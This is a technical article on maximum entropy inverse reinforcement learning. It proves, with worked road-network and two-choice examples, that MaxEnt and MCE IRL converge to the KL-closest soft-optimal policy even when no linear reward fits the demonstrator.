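# What maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning converges to when no linear reward fits the demonstrator

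## Inferring a linear reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goals of a *demonstrator* (a person, an animal or a program) from its behaviour. A learner watches the demonstrator act in an environment and looks for a *reward*, a numerical score for states and actions, that would explain what it did. Biologists use the method to study animals, and engineers use it to give robots objectives that are hard to specify by hand. It is closely related to revealed preference in economics, where researchers infer tastes from choices.

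Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2008, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of quantities the researcher has chosen to measure, and that the demonstrator pursues it with some randomness. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for a real driver or mouse. Among the policies its model allows, the estimator still converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the demonstrator, which is roughly the one that predicts the demonstrator best. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a wrong reward can be acceptable for copying the behaviour but not for learning the demonstrator's actual preferences.

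### A driver choosing roads

The environment is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state and action. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built one from the road network around Pittsburgh. Its roughly 300,000 states are road segments, and its 900,000 actions are moves from one segment to another at an intersection. The destination is a state where the trip ends and no further penalties accrue. Transitions are deterministic because a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road, whereas they would be random for a helicopter pilot in gusty air.

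A *trajectory* $\tau$ is one complete sequence of states and actions, in this case one trip. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, so it can describe a driver who sometimes goes one way and sometimes another. *Features* are the measured quantities from which the researcher builds the reward. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 of them: miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and counts of each kind of turn. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the list of features of action $a$ in state $s$. A *linear reward* is then

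$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a),$$

with one weight in $\theta$ for each feature. The set of all such rewards is the *span* of the features. A driver's dislike of the street where they once had an accident lies outside the span, unless some combination of features happens to pick that street out. Linear rewards are still standard: Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume one.

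The *feature averages* $\mu(\pi)$ are the expected totals of the features over a trajectory under policy $\pi$. Because the reward is linear, the expected reward of a policy is $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$.

A much smaller network is enough to show the arithmetic. A driver going from home to an office comes to a junction, where going straight on leads to the office and turning leads to a second junction. From there, going straight on and turning both lead to the office. The three possible trips therefore have zero, one and two turns, and the number of turns is the only feature. If the driver takes the direct road from Monday to Friday and the two-turn road on Saturday and Sunday, the feature average is 4/7, or about 0.57 turns per trip.

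### Many rewards and many policies

If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is optimal for it. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the same policies optimal. Ng and Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this ambiguity "degeneracy", and proposed picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies.

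Assuming a noisy demonstrator removes some of the ambiguity, because the amount of noise gives information about the reward's scale, but some ambiguity remains. Suppose the small network had a second feature that counted arrivals at the office. Every trip has exactly one arrival, so the feature's weight could take any value without changing how trips compare in reward. A related case is *potential shaping*, where a bonus for entering a place exactly cancels a penalty for leaving it. Villin and colleagues describe such directions in weight space as having zero curvature, meaning that no number of demonstrations in the same environment gives any information about them.

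In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can perform as well as the demonstrator without finding the true reward weights. If a policy's feature averages equal the demonstrator's, the two have the same expected reward under every linear reward, including the true one. If the feature averages differ by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, the expected true rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of the true weight vector.

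Their algorithm maintains a collection of policies. In each round, it finds the weights of bounded length under which the demonstrator outscores every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops once the margin is small enough. The final mixture picks one policy at random from the collection at the start of each trajectory and follows it throughout, with probabilities set so that the mixture's feature averages are close to the demonstrator's.

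In the small network, the result is a mixture of "never turn" and "always turn", since one of those is optimal for any nonzero weight. To average 4/7 turns, the coin must give the direct road a probability of 5/7. This reproduces the weekday-and-weekend driver only by luck. A driver who takes the direct road on three days and the one-turn road on four also averages 4/7 turns, so the algorithm would return the same mixture. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that matching feature averages is itself ambiguous.

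### Entropy and the 2008 model

Their way of settling the ambiguity uses *entropy*, the standard measure of how uncertain a distribution is. For probabilities $p_i$ it equals $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, in units called nats. A fair coin has entropy 0.693 nats, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325. The maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the most uncertain distribution that agrees with what is known. Here what is known is the feature averages. Three drivers with the same average look like this:

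| Behaviour | No turns | One turn | Two turns | Average turns | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday and weekend driver | 5/7 | 0 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 0.598 |
| Driver who never turns twice | 3/7 | 4/7 | 0 | 4/7 | 0.683 |
| Maximum entropy | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 0.956 |

In the last row each extra turn halves the probability of the trip, and this is the general pattern. Among all distributions over trajectories with given feature averages, the one with the highest entropy has the form

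$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the feature total of the trajectory and $Z(\theta)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the 2008 model, *MaxEnt IRL*. Trips with equal reward are equally likely, and a trip's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The weights come out of the mathematics as the multipliers that enforce the feature averages. Reading them as a reward is an interpretation, and a natural one if the demonstrator really does choose this way.

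Distributions of this form, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, make up an *exponential family*. The small network's family has one distribution for each value of the turn weight. At $\theta = -\ln 2 \approx -0.693$, the three trips have relative weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4, as shown in the last row of the table.

*KL divergence* measures how badly one distribution predicts another. It is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when $p$ is true:

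$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence from a fair coin to the nine-in-ten distribution is 0.511 nats per toss, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.368. Because the order matters, there are two ways to define which member of a family is closest to the demonstrator. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call the definition that puts the demonstrator first the moment projection, or M-projection, and note that it is usually computed by maximising likelihood. This is the order that matters for maximum entropy methods. The divergence from the weekday-and-weekend driver to the maximum entropy row is 0.357 nats per trip.

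### Causal entropy and soft-optimal policies

The 2008 formula is exact when transitions are deterministic, but with random transitions it needs an approximation that can make the modelled demonstrator look fond of risk. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by changing which uncertainty to maximise. *Causal entropy* is the total uncertainty of the actions, each given only what the demonstrator knew when taking it:

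$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the policy may vary with time. The randomness of the environment adds nothing to it directly, and future states cannot influence earlier actions. A recent extension to very large populations of interacting agents, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), keeps the same meaning of "causal".

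The 2010 estimator, *MCE IRL*, picks the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose feature averages match the demonstrator's. Ziebart and colleagues justify this choice because the policy assumes as little as possible beyond those averages, and because it has the smallest worst-case log loss against any demonstrator who shares them. Their derivation requires that some policy can achieve the averages and that the solution gives every action positive probability. If a driver never turns, for example, the second condition fails and the weight on turns tends to minus infinity.

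The solution has a useful description. It is the policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, for some weights $\theta$. Such a policy is *soft-optimal*, and there is exactly one for each reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it by *soft value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the trajectory. Without discounting, and with $V_T = 0$, the equations are

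$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big).$$

$Q$ is the value of taking an action and then acting soft-optimally, and $V$ is the value of a state. This recursion takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over actions, where ordinary value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy, takes a maximum. $V$ is therefore higher when a state has several good actions rather than one.

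With a turn weight of $-0.693$ in the small network, going straight at the second junction is worth 0 and turning is worth $-0.693$, so that junction has value $\ln(1 + 1/2) = 0.405$. Going straight at the first junction is worth 0, and turning is worth $-0.693 + 0.405 = -0.288$. The driver goes straight with probability 4/7 at the first junction and 2/3 at the second. Multiplying these probabilities along each road gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same distribution as before. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two models coincide whenever transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, with $Z(\theta) = \exp V_0(s_0)$.

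The *model family* consists of all the soft-optimal policies for linear rewards in the given features. These are easily confused with *Boltzmann-rational* policies, which many researchers use to model people. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on. With a turn weight of zero, all three roads have the same reward. A soft-optimal driver then takes each road a third of the time, but a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the direct road half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each.

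### The fitting loop

What remains is to find the weights. The expected log-likelihood of the demonstrator's trajectories, from a fixed starting state $s_0$, works out as

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \mu_D - V_0(s_0) + \text{constant},$$

where $\mu_D$ stands for the demonstrator's feature averages. Differentiating the soft value equations step by step shows that the gradient of $V_0(s_0)$ is $\mu(\pi_\theta)$, the model's own feature averages. So

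$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mu_D - \mu(\pi_\theta),$$

the demonstrator's feature averages minus the model's. If the demonstrator turns less often than the model, the weight on turns should go down. The loop is as follows.

1. Compute $\mu_D$ from the demonstrations and start from some weights, for instance all zeros.
2. Run soft value iteration backwards to get the soft-optimal policy for the current weights.
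3. Run that policy forwards from the starting state, computing how often it visits each state and takes each action, and add up the features to get $\mu(\pi_\theta)$.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction $\mu_D - \mu(\pi_\theta)$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the difference is negligible.

For the weekday-and-weekend driver, the loop starts with a weight of zero, where the model averages one turn per trip and the driver averages 0.571. With a step size of one, the weight moves to $-0.43$, then $-0.58$, then $-0.64$, and converges to about $-0.69$. Because $L$ is concave, the loop can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global maximum.

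The loop uses only $\mu_D$ from the demonstrations. It does not check whether the driver resembles the fitted model in any other respect, and here they differ, since the fitted model takes the one-turn road on two days in seven and the driver never takes it.

### Two sources of misspecification

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem well-specified if some reward in the assumed class has a soft-optimal policy that reproduces the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories, and misspecified otherwise. The weekday-and-weekend driver is a misspecified case. In every member of the family, the probability of the one-turn trip is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the other two trips, so no turn weight produces a driver who takes both the direct road and the two-turn road but never the one-turn road.

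Noise alone does not make the model misspecified if its weights are unrestricted. A driver who is twice as random as the model assumes behaves exactly like a driver of standard randomness with weights half as large, so the model can still fit the behaviour. Villin and colleagues do treat a wrongly assumed noise level as a kind of misspecification, which makes sense when the scale of the reward matters.

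A demonstrator can fall outside the family by having a true reward outside the span of the features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) uses a robot arm with three features: efficiency of motion, keeping a cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. When a person demonstrated "close to the table" imperfectly, the robot still inferred the right weights, but with less confidence than from a perfect simulated demonstration. But if a person cares about something that none of the three features measures, no weights are right. Even so, Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a linear part plus a leftover, a policy that their method finds falls short of the demonstrator by at most an amount proportional to the largest leftover.

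A linear reward can also fail to fit because the demonstrator, despite having one, is not soft-optimal for it. Skalse and Abate list some well-documented departures from soft-optimality. People discount the future hyperbolically, which leads them to reverse their own plans, and they are often sensitive to risk. They think no behavioural model will ever be entirely free of such mismatches, which seems right. Chan and colleagues found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that when a robot models a systematically irrational person as noisily rational, its inferences about the reward can be worse than its prior guess. Getting just the type of irrationality right helped a great deal.

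MaxEnt IRL uses only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a demonstrator whose reward lies outside the span of the features from one who chooses differently than the model assumes. In the small network, suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver has a true reward of $-0.693$ per turn, which is in the span. This driver goes straight with probability 2/3 at each junction, and so makes the three trips with probabilities 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. A soft-optimal driver, who chooses as the model assumes, has the same dislike of turns but also a reward of $-0.405$ per junction, a feature the model lacks. The direct road passes one junction and the others pass two, so this driver makes the trips with the same probabilities. With turns as its only feature, MaxEnt IRL gives both drivers a weight of $-0.955$, more than a third too large in magnitude. The fit still looks excellent, with a remaining KL divergence of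 about 0.003 nats per trip.

The example generalizes, because any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward $r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. With that reward, the soft value equations give $V = 0$ in every state, so the soft-optimal policy is $\pi$ itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same construction to connect inverse reinforcement learning with directly fitting a policy. One can therefore always redescribe an odd way of choosing as soft-optimal choice with an odd reward. A researcher could avoid both kinds of misspecification for such a demonstrator by giving every state-action pair its own feature, but the resulting "reward" might just be a copy of the policy.

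Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a demonstrator into a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. They observe that every reward is compatible with every policy under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not resolve this ambiguity, because a driver who dislikes turns and plans sensibly makes exactly the same trips as one who loves turns and plans perversely, and the second description is hardly longer than the first.

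## Proof that the estimator finds the closest policy in the family

The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe affects what the fitted weights mean, but not which policy the estimator fits. That policy depends on the demonstrations only through their feature averages. However those averages were produced, the member of the model family that matches them also has the smallest KL divergence from the demonstrator. The proof takes a few lines of algebra when transitions are deterministic, and one more step when they are random. Neither version assumes that a linear reward fits, or even that the demonstrator has a reward.

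### The KL difference identity

Take deterministic transitions, a fixed starting state and finitely many trajectories. A member of the family gives trajectory $\tau$ the probability $p_\theta(\tau) = \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(\tau))/Z(\theta)$. Write $A(\theta)$ for $\ln Z(\theta)$, and $q$ for the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories, which can be any distribution at all. For two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

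$$\ln \frac{p_{\theta_1}(\tau)}{p_{\theta_2}(\tau)} = (\theta_1 - \theta_2)\cdot\phi(\tau) + A(\theta_2) - A(\theta_1).$$

The trajectory enters the right-hand side only through its feature total. Averaging over the demonstrator's trajectories therefore turns $\phi(\tau)$ into the feature averages $\mu_D$. The average of the left-hand side is a difference of two KL divergences, because the terms in $\ln q$ cancel. So

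$$D(q \,\|\, p_{\theta_2}) - D(q \,\|\, p_{\theta_1}) = A(\theta_2) - A(\theta_1) + \mu_D \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

Dymetman (2026) calls this the KL difference identity in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. He derives much of the standard theory of exponential families from just this identity and the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

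We can check the equation with the weekday-and-weekend driver. Let $\theta_1 = -\ln 2$, the fitted turn weight, and $\theta_2 = 0$, which gives the uniform distribution over the three roads. Then $Z(\theta_1) = 1.75$ and $Z(\theta_2) = 3$, so the right-hand side is $\ln 3 - \ln 1.75 - \tfrac{4}{7}\ln 2 = 0.143$. The driver's divergence is 0.500 nats from the uniform distribution and 0.357 nats from the fitted one, so the left-hand side is also 0.143.

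### The Pythagorean identity

The KL difference identity holds for every $q$, so it holds when $q$ is $p_{\theta_1}$ itself. One divergence on the left is then zero, and the feature averages are the model's own, $\mu_{\theta_1}$:

$$D(p_{\theta_1} \,\|\, p_{\theta_2}) = A(\theta_2) - A(\theta_1) + \mu_{\theta_1} \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

Subtracting this from the general identity removes the $A$ terms and leaves

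$$D(q \,\|\, p_{\theta_2}) = D(q \,\|\, p_{\theta_1}) + D(p_{\theta_1} \,\|\, p_{\theta_2}) + (\mu_D - \mu_{\theta_1}) \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

Now suppose that some weights $\theta^*$ make the model's feature averages equal the demonstrator's, and put $\theta_1 = \theta^*$. The last term vanishes whatever $\theta_2$ is. Writing $p^*$ for $p_{\theta^*}$,

$$D(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = D(q \,\|\, p^*) + D(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

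This is the Pythagorean identity, with KL divergence in place of squared distance and the right angle at $p^*$. The first term on the right does not depend on $\theta$. The second is zero when $p_\theta = p^*$ and positive otherwise. So $p^*$ is the unique closest member of the family to the demonstrator, although several weight vectors may produce it if some features are redundant.

The first term is the residual divergence. No choice of weights can reduce it, and it is zero only if the family contains the demonstrator. Misspecification therefore adds the same constant to the loss at every $\theta$, and the shape of the loss around the minimum is the same as if $p^*$ had produced the data.

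It remains to show that matching weights exist and that the fitting loop finds them. Maximising the expected log-likelihood is the same as minimising $f(\theta) = A(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu_D$. Drop any redundant features first, such as a count of office arrivals that equals one on every trip. Suppose that $\mu_D$ lies strictly inside the region of feature averages that mixtures of trajectories can produce, at a distance of at least $r$ from its edge. Then in any direction, some trajectory has a feature total at least $r$ further out than $\mu_D$. That trajectory contributes one term to $Z(\theta)$, which is enough to give

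$$f(\theta) \ge r\,\|\theta\|.$$

The function grows without limit in every direction, so it has a minimum at finite weights. Its gradient there is zero, and the gradient is $\mu_{\theta} - \mu_D$, so the averages match. This is Dymetman's argument for the existence of matching weights, slightly simplified. Because $f$ is convex, gradient steps that are small enough converge to the minimum. (If $\mu_D$ lies on the edge of the region, finite weights may not attain the minimum.)

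In practice the loop stops a little early. The identity with the leftover term then gives a bound on the damage:

$$D(q \,\|\, p_\theta) - D(q \,\|\, p^*) \le (\mu_D - \mu_\theta)\cdot(\theta^* - \theta).$$

For the weekday-and-weekend driver, three steps of the loop bring the weight to $-0.64$, where the model still averages 0.028 turns too many. The target weight is 0.051 away, so the extra divergence is at most about 0.0014 nats, and its true value is half that.

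### The highest-entropy description

Weights of zero make all $N$ trajectories equally likely. The divergence of any distribution $q$ from this uniform one is $\ln N - H(q)$. Substituting $\theta = 0$ in the Pythagorean identity therefore gives

$$\ln N - H(q) = D(q \,\|\, p^*) + \ln N - H(p^*),$$

and hence

$$D(q \,\|\, p^*) = H(p^*) - H(q).$$

This holds for every distribution $q$ with the feature averages $\mu_D$. Since the left-hand side can't be negative, no such $q$ has higher entropy than $p^*$. So the member of the family closest to the demonstrator also has the highest entropy of any distribution with the demonstrator's feature averages, and the residual divergence is its entropy minus the demonstrator's.

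The three drivers from the small network all average 4/7 turns, so they all have the same projection, the maximum entropy driver. Subtracting the other two drivers' entropies from the projection's gives residuals of 0.357 nats for the weekday-and-weekend driver and 0.273 for the driver who never turns twice.

The two descriptions give different reasons for using the estimator. The maximum entropy description treats the feature averages as all that one knows, which a sceptic may question. The KL description doesn't rely on the maximum entropy principle, since a researcher who wants the best log loss within the family arrives at the same policy.

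The result is older than inverse reinforcement learning. Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995), in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, proved that each of four properties determines the same distribution: it belongs to the family and matches the averages; it satisfies the Pythagorean identity; it has the highest likelihood in the family; and, among distributions that match the averages, it has the highest entropy relative to a chosen starting distribution. They included the family's limits in the family so that a best fit exists even when no finite weights produce it.

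They modeled the spelling of English words. One feature counted lower-case letters, and its fitted weight was about 1.944, which makes a string with a lower-case letter in a given position about seven times as likely as the same string without one there. Nobody would interpret that weight as a preference, and the algebra is the same for a driver, so interpreting a driver's weights as a reward requires a separate justification.

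### A demonstrator who repeats choices

In a slightly richer example, a demonstrator makes two choices in a row, each 0 or 1. The second state records the first choice, so a policy can take it into account. This demonstrator tends to repeat its first choice. It picks 1 twice 60% of the time, 0 twice 30% of the time, and each of the two mixed sequences 5% of the time. After a 1, it therefore picks 1 again 92% of the time, and after a 0, it switches to 1 only 14% of the time.

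The features are the two picks, with one weight for each. At the second pick, choosing 1 earns a reward of $\theta_2$ and choosing 0 earns a reward of 0 in either state, so both states have the same soft value, $\ln(1 + e^{\theta_2})$. The first pick doesn't affect this value, so every policy in the family makes the two picks independently, choosing 1 with probability $e^{\theta_i}/(1+e^{\theta_i})$ at pick $i$.

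The demonstrator picks 1 with probability 65% the first time and 65% the second time. Matching these averages requires

$$\theta_1 = \theta_2 = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.619.$$

The projection makes each pick independently, choosing 1 with probability 65%. Its entropy is 1.295 nats and the demonstrator's is 0.967, so the residual divergence is 0.328 nats. The Pythagorean identity holds for any other policy in the family, such as one that tosses a fair coin for each pick. The demonstrator's divergence from the fair-coin policy is 0.419 nats, the sum of the residual 0.328 and the projection's divergence from the fair-coin policy, 0.091.

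The table compares the projection $p^*$ with the member of the family that comes closest when the two arguments of the divergence trade places.

| | Demonstrator $q$ | Minimises $D(q\,\|\,p)$ | Minimises $D(p\,\|\,q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 then 1 | 60% | 42.3% | 76.7% |
| 0 then 0 | 30% | 12.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 then 0 | 5% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| 0 then 1 | 5% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| Chance of a 1 at each pick | 65% | 65% | 87.6% |
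| $D(q\,\|\,p)$, nats | 0 | 0.328 | 0.666 |
| $D(p\,\|\,q)$, nats | 0 | 0.431 | 0.312 |

The policy in the last column, which MaxEnt IRL does not compute, concentrates on the demonstrator's favourite sequence and almost never produces the second favourite. It does not match the feature averages, and its extra log loss on the demonstrator's behaviour is twice the projection's. But it avoids the mixed sequences better than the projection does, so someone who mainly wants to avoid what the demonstrator rarely does might prefer it.

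### The names of the projections

The literature has several names for these minimisations, and sometimes the same name refers to different ones. Osa and colleagues define the M-projection, which MaxEnt IRL computes, and the I-projection (for "information"), which minimises $D(p\,\|\,q)$ over the models $p$. They note that when a distribution has several peaks, the M-projection averages over them while the I-projection concentrates on one. The last column of the table above shows the I-projection.

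Dymetman follows the information theorists Csiszár and Matúš in calling the M-projection the "reverse I-projection". In *Projection Theorems of Divergences and Likelihood Maximization Methods*, Gayen and Kumar (2017) call a projection "reverse" if the minimisation is over the second argument and "forward" if it is over the first. Information geometry, which treats families of distributions as curved spaces, uses the terms "m-projection" and "e-projection". The letter refers to the type of path that joins a point to its projection, either mixture or exponential (*Reverse em-problem based on Bregman divergence*, 2024). The m-projection onto an exponential family is the M-projection.

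$p^*$ is also an I-projection, but of the uniform distribution. Of all distributions that match the demonstrator's averages, $p^*$ has the highest entropy. Equivalently, it is the one nearest to uniform, where finding the nearest means minimising the KL divergence over its first argument.

| Starting point | Set to search | Minimises | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator $q$ | Model family | $D(q\,\|\,p)$ over $p$ | M-projection, m-projection, reverse I-projection |
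| Uniform distribution $u$ | Distributions with averages $\mu_D$ | $D(p\,\|\,u)$ over $p$ | I-projection, e-projection, forward I-projection |

Both rows of this table lead to $p^*$. Gayen and Kumar credit Csiszár and Shields with the general result that a reverse projection onto an exponential family is a forward projection onto a set defined by averages. This helps with computation because it replaces a search over a curved family with a system of equations for the averages. In this report, "the projection" always means $p^*$, the member of the model family.

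### Why random transitions need another argument

When transitions are random, one could multiply the transition probabilities into the 2008 formula and carry on as before:

$$\hat p_\theta(\tau) \propto \exp(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This is still an exponential family, and all the identities above hold for it. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) defines the MaxEnt IRL problem as minimising the KL divergence from the expert's trajectories to a model of this form. This minimisation is exactly the projection when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, the closest member of the family may be a distribution that no policy can produce.

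Suppose a driver can take a safe road or a shortcut, and the shortcut is jammed half the time. The only feature is whether the driver meets a jam, and its reward weight is $\theta$. The driver takes the shortcut on 40% of days and so meets a jam on 20%. MCE IRL can fit this behavior exactly. The shortcut has an expected reward of $\theta/2$ and the safe road has a reward of 0, so the model's odds of taking the shortcut are $e^{\theta/2}$. Setting these equal to the driver's odds of $2/3$ gives $\theta = 2\ln(2/3) \approx -0.811$.

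In the formula above, the three outcomes (safe road, clear shortcut, jammed shortcut) have relative weights $1$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12 e^\theta$. Matching the 20% of jams gives $e^\theta = 0.75$, or $\theta = -0.288$. Under the fitted model, the driver takes the shortcut on 47% of days, and it is jammed on only 43% of those. The model therefore fits the low number of jams partly by lowering the chance that the shortcut is jammed. Gleave and Toyer describe the general problem that an agent in such a model can in effect choose a favourable outcome as if it were an action, with a penalty in log-probability.

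The MCE IRL family avoids this because every member is a policy acting in the real environment. But its trajectory distributions don't form an exponential family, so the log ratio no longer depends on a trajectory only through its feature total, as it did in the first step of the proof. That property still holds on average, which is enough for the proof.

### Telescoping the soft values

The soft value equations give the log-probability of an action as

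$$\ln \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) = \theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big] - V_t(s_t).$$

The middle term is the value that the agent expects at the next state. Replace it with the value of the state that actually came next, and subtract the difference,

$$\delta_t = V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big],$$

which measures how lucky the transition was. Now add up the steps. The value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last values survive, and the last is zero. Writing $V_0(\theta)$ for the soft value of the starting state under weights $\theta$,

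$$\sum_t \ln \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) = \theta\cdot\phi(\tau) - V_0(\theta) - \sum_t \delta_t.$$

The luck terms average to zero once the state and action are known, because the environment alone decides what comes next. This is true for any demonstrator, however odd, as long as it acts in the same environment. Taking the average over the demonstrator's trajectories,

$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t \ln \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \theta\cdot\mu_D - V_0(\theta).$$

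The full log-likelihood also contains the log-probabilities of the transitions and the starting state, which don't depend on the weights. This proves the formula for $L(\theta)$ that the fitting loop is based on. If the starting state varies, $V_0(\theta)$ is the average over starting states.

The transition probabilities also cancel in the KL divergence between two policies' trajectories. Writing $\pi_D$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\pi_\theta$ for the soft-optimal one,

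$$D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = V_0(\theta) - \big[\theta\cdot\mu_D + H(\pi_D)\big].$$

On the right-hand side, $V_0(\theta)$ is the most reward plus causal entropy that any policy can achieve under the weights $\theta$, and the bracket is what the demonstrator achieves, so the divergence is the demonstrator's shortfall. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for general bounded rewards, not just linear ones. In the two-choice example, the best achievable total at the fitted weights is 2.100, and the demonstrator gets 0.805 in reward and 0.967 in entropy, which leaves a shortfall of 0.328. MCE IRL chooses the weights that minimize this shortfall, which never reaches zero for a misspecified demonstrator.

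### The Pythagorean identity for MCE IRL

From here the proof repeats the deterministic one with $V_0$ in place of $A$. Take weights $\theta^*$ whose soft-optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the demonstrator's feature averages. The formula for the divergence gives

$$D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*) = V_0(\theta) - V_0(\theta^*) + \mu_D\cdot(\theta^* - \theta).$$

The demonstrator's entropy has cancelled, and the right-hand side involves the demonstrator only through $\mu_D$. Any other policy with the same averages must give the same answer, and $\pi^*$ is one. Putting it in the demonstrator's place turns the left-hand side into $D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Therefore

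$$D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*) + D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

So $\pi^*$ is the closest soft-optimal policy to the demonstrator, and any other policy that ties with it has the same distribution over trajectories. (Two policies can differ in states that neither ever reaches.)

Matching weights exist under the same condition as before, with the averages of policies replacing the averages of mixtures of trajectories. Causal entropy is never negative for a finite set of actions, so $V_0(\theta)$ is at least $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, and $V_0(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu_D$ again grows at least as fast as $r\|\theta\|$. This difference is convex because $V_0$ is the maximum over policies of functions that are linear in $\theta$ plus a constant.

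Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the entropy formula. The soft-optimal policy for a reward of zero maximises causal entropy alone, and a policy's divergence from it is the amount of causal entropy it gives up. Hence

$$D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*) = H(\pi^*) - H(\pi_D).$$

The residual divergence is the causal entropy of the projection minus that of the demonstrator, and $\pi^*$ has the highest causal entropy of any policy with those feature averages. Ziebart and colleagues started from this maximum-entropy description in 2010. Gleave and Toyer use Lagrange multipliers to derive the policy from it, and note that the maximisation is not generally convex in the action probabilities. The Pythagorean identity proves that $\pi^*$ is the maximiser without requiring convexity in the policy.

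The formula would be wrong with ordinary trajectory entropy, which also includes the randomness of the transitions. Two policies with the same feature averages can visit states whose transitions differ in randomness, but the transition terms cancel in the KL divergence.

Real demonstrators may also remember things that the state leaves out. The proof still works, because the luck terms average to zero whatever the demonstrator remembers, but it must then use the general form of causal entropy given in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017), in which each action's entropy is conditional on all the states so far and all the earlier actions. Suppose the second state in the two-choice example did not record the first pick. Someone who measured the entropy of each pick given only the current state would get 1.295 nats for the demonstrator, the same as for the projection,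 and would wrongly conclude that the fit was perfect. Given the history, the demonstrator's entropy is still 0.967 nats and the residual is still 0.328.

### Unlimited data and finite data

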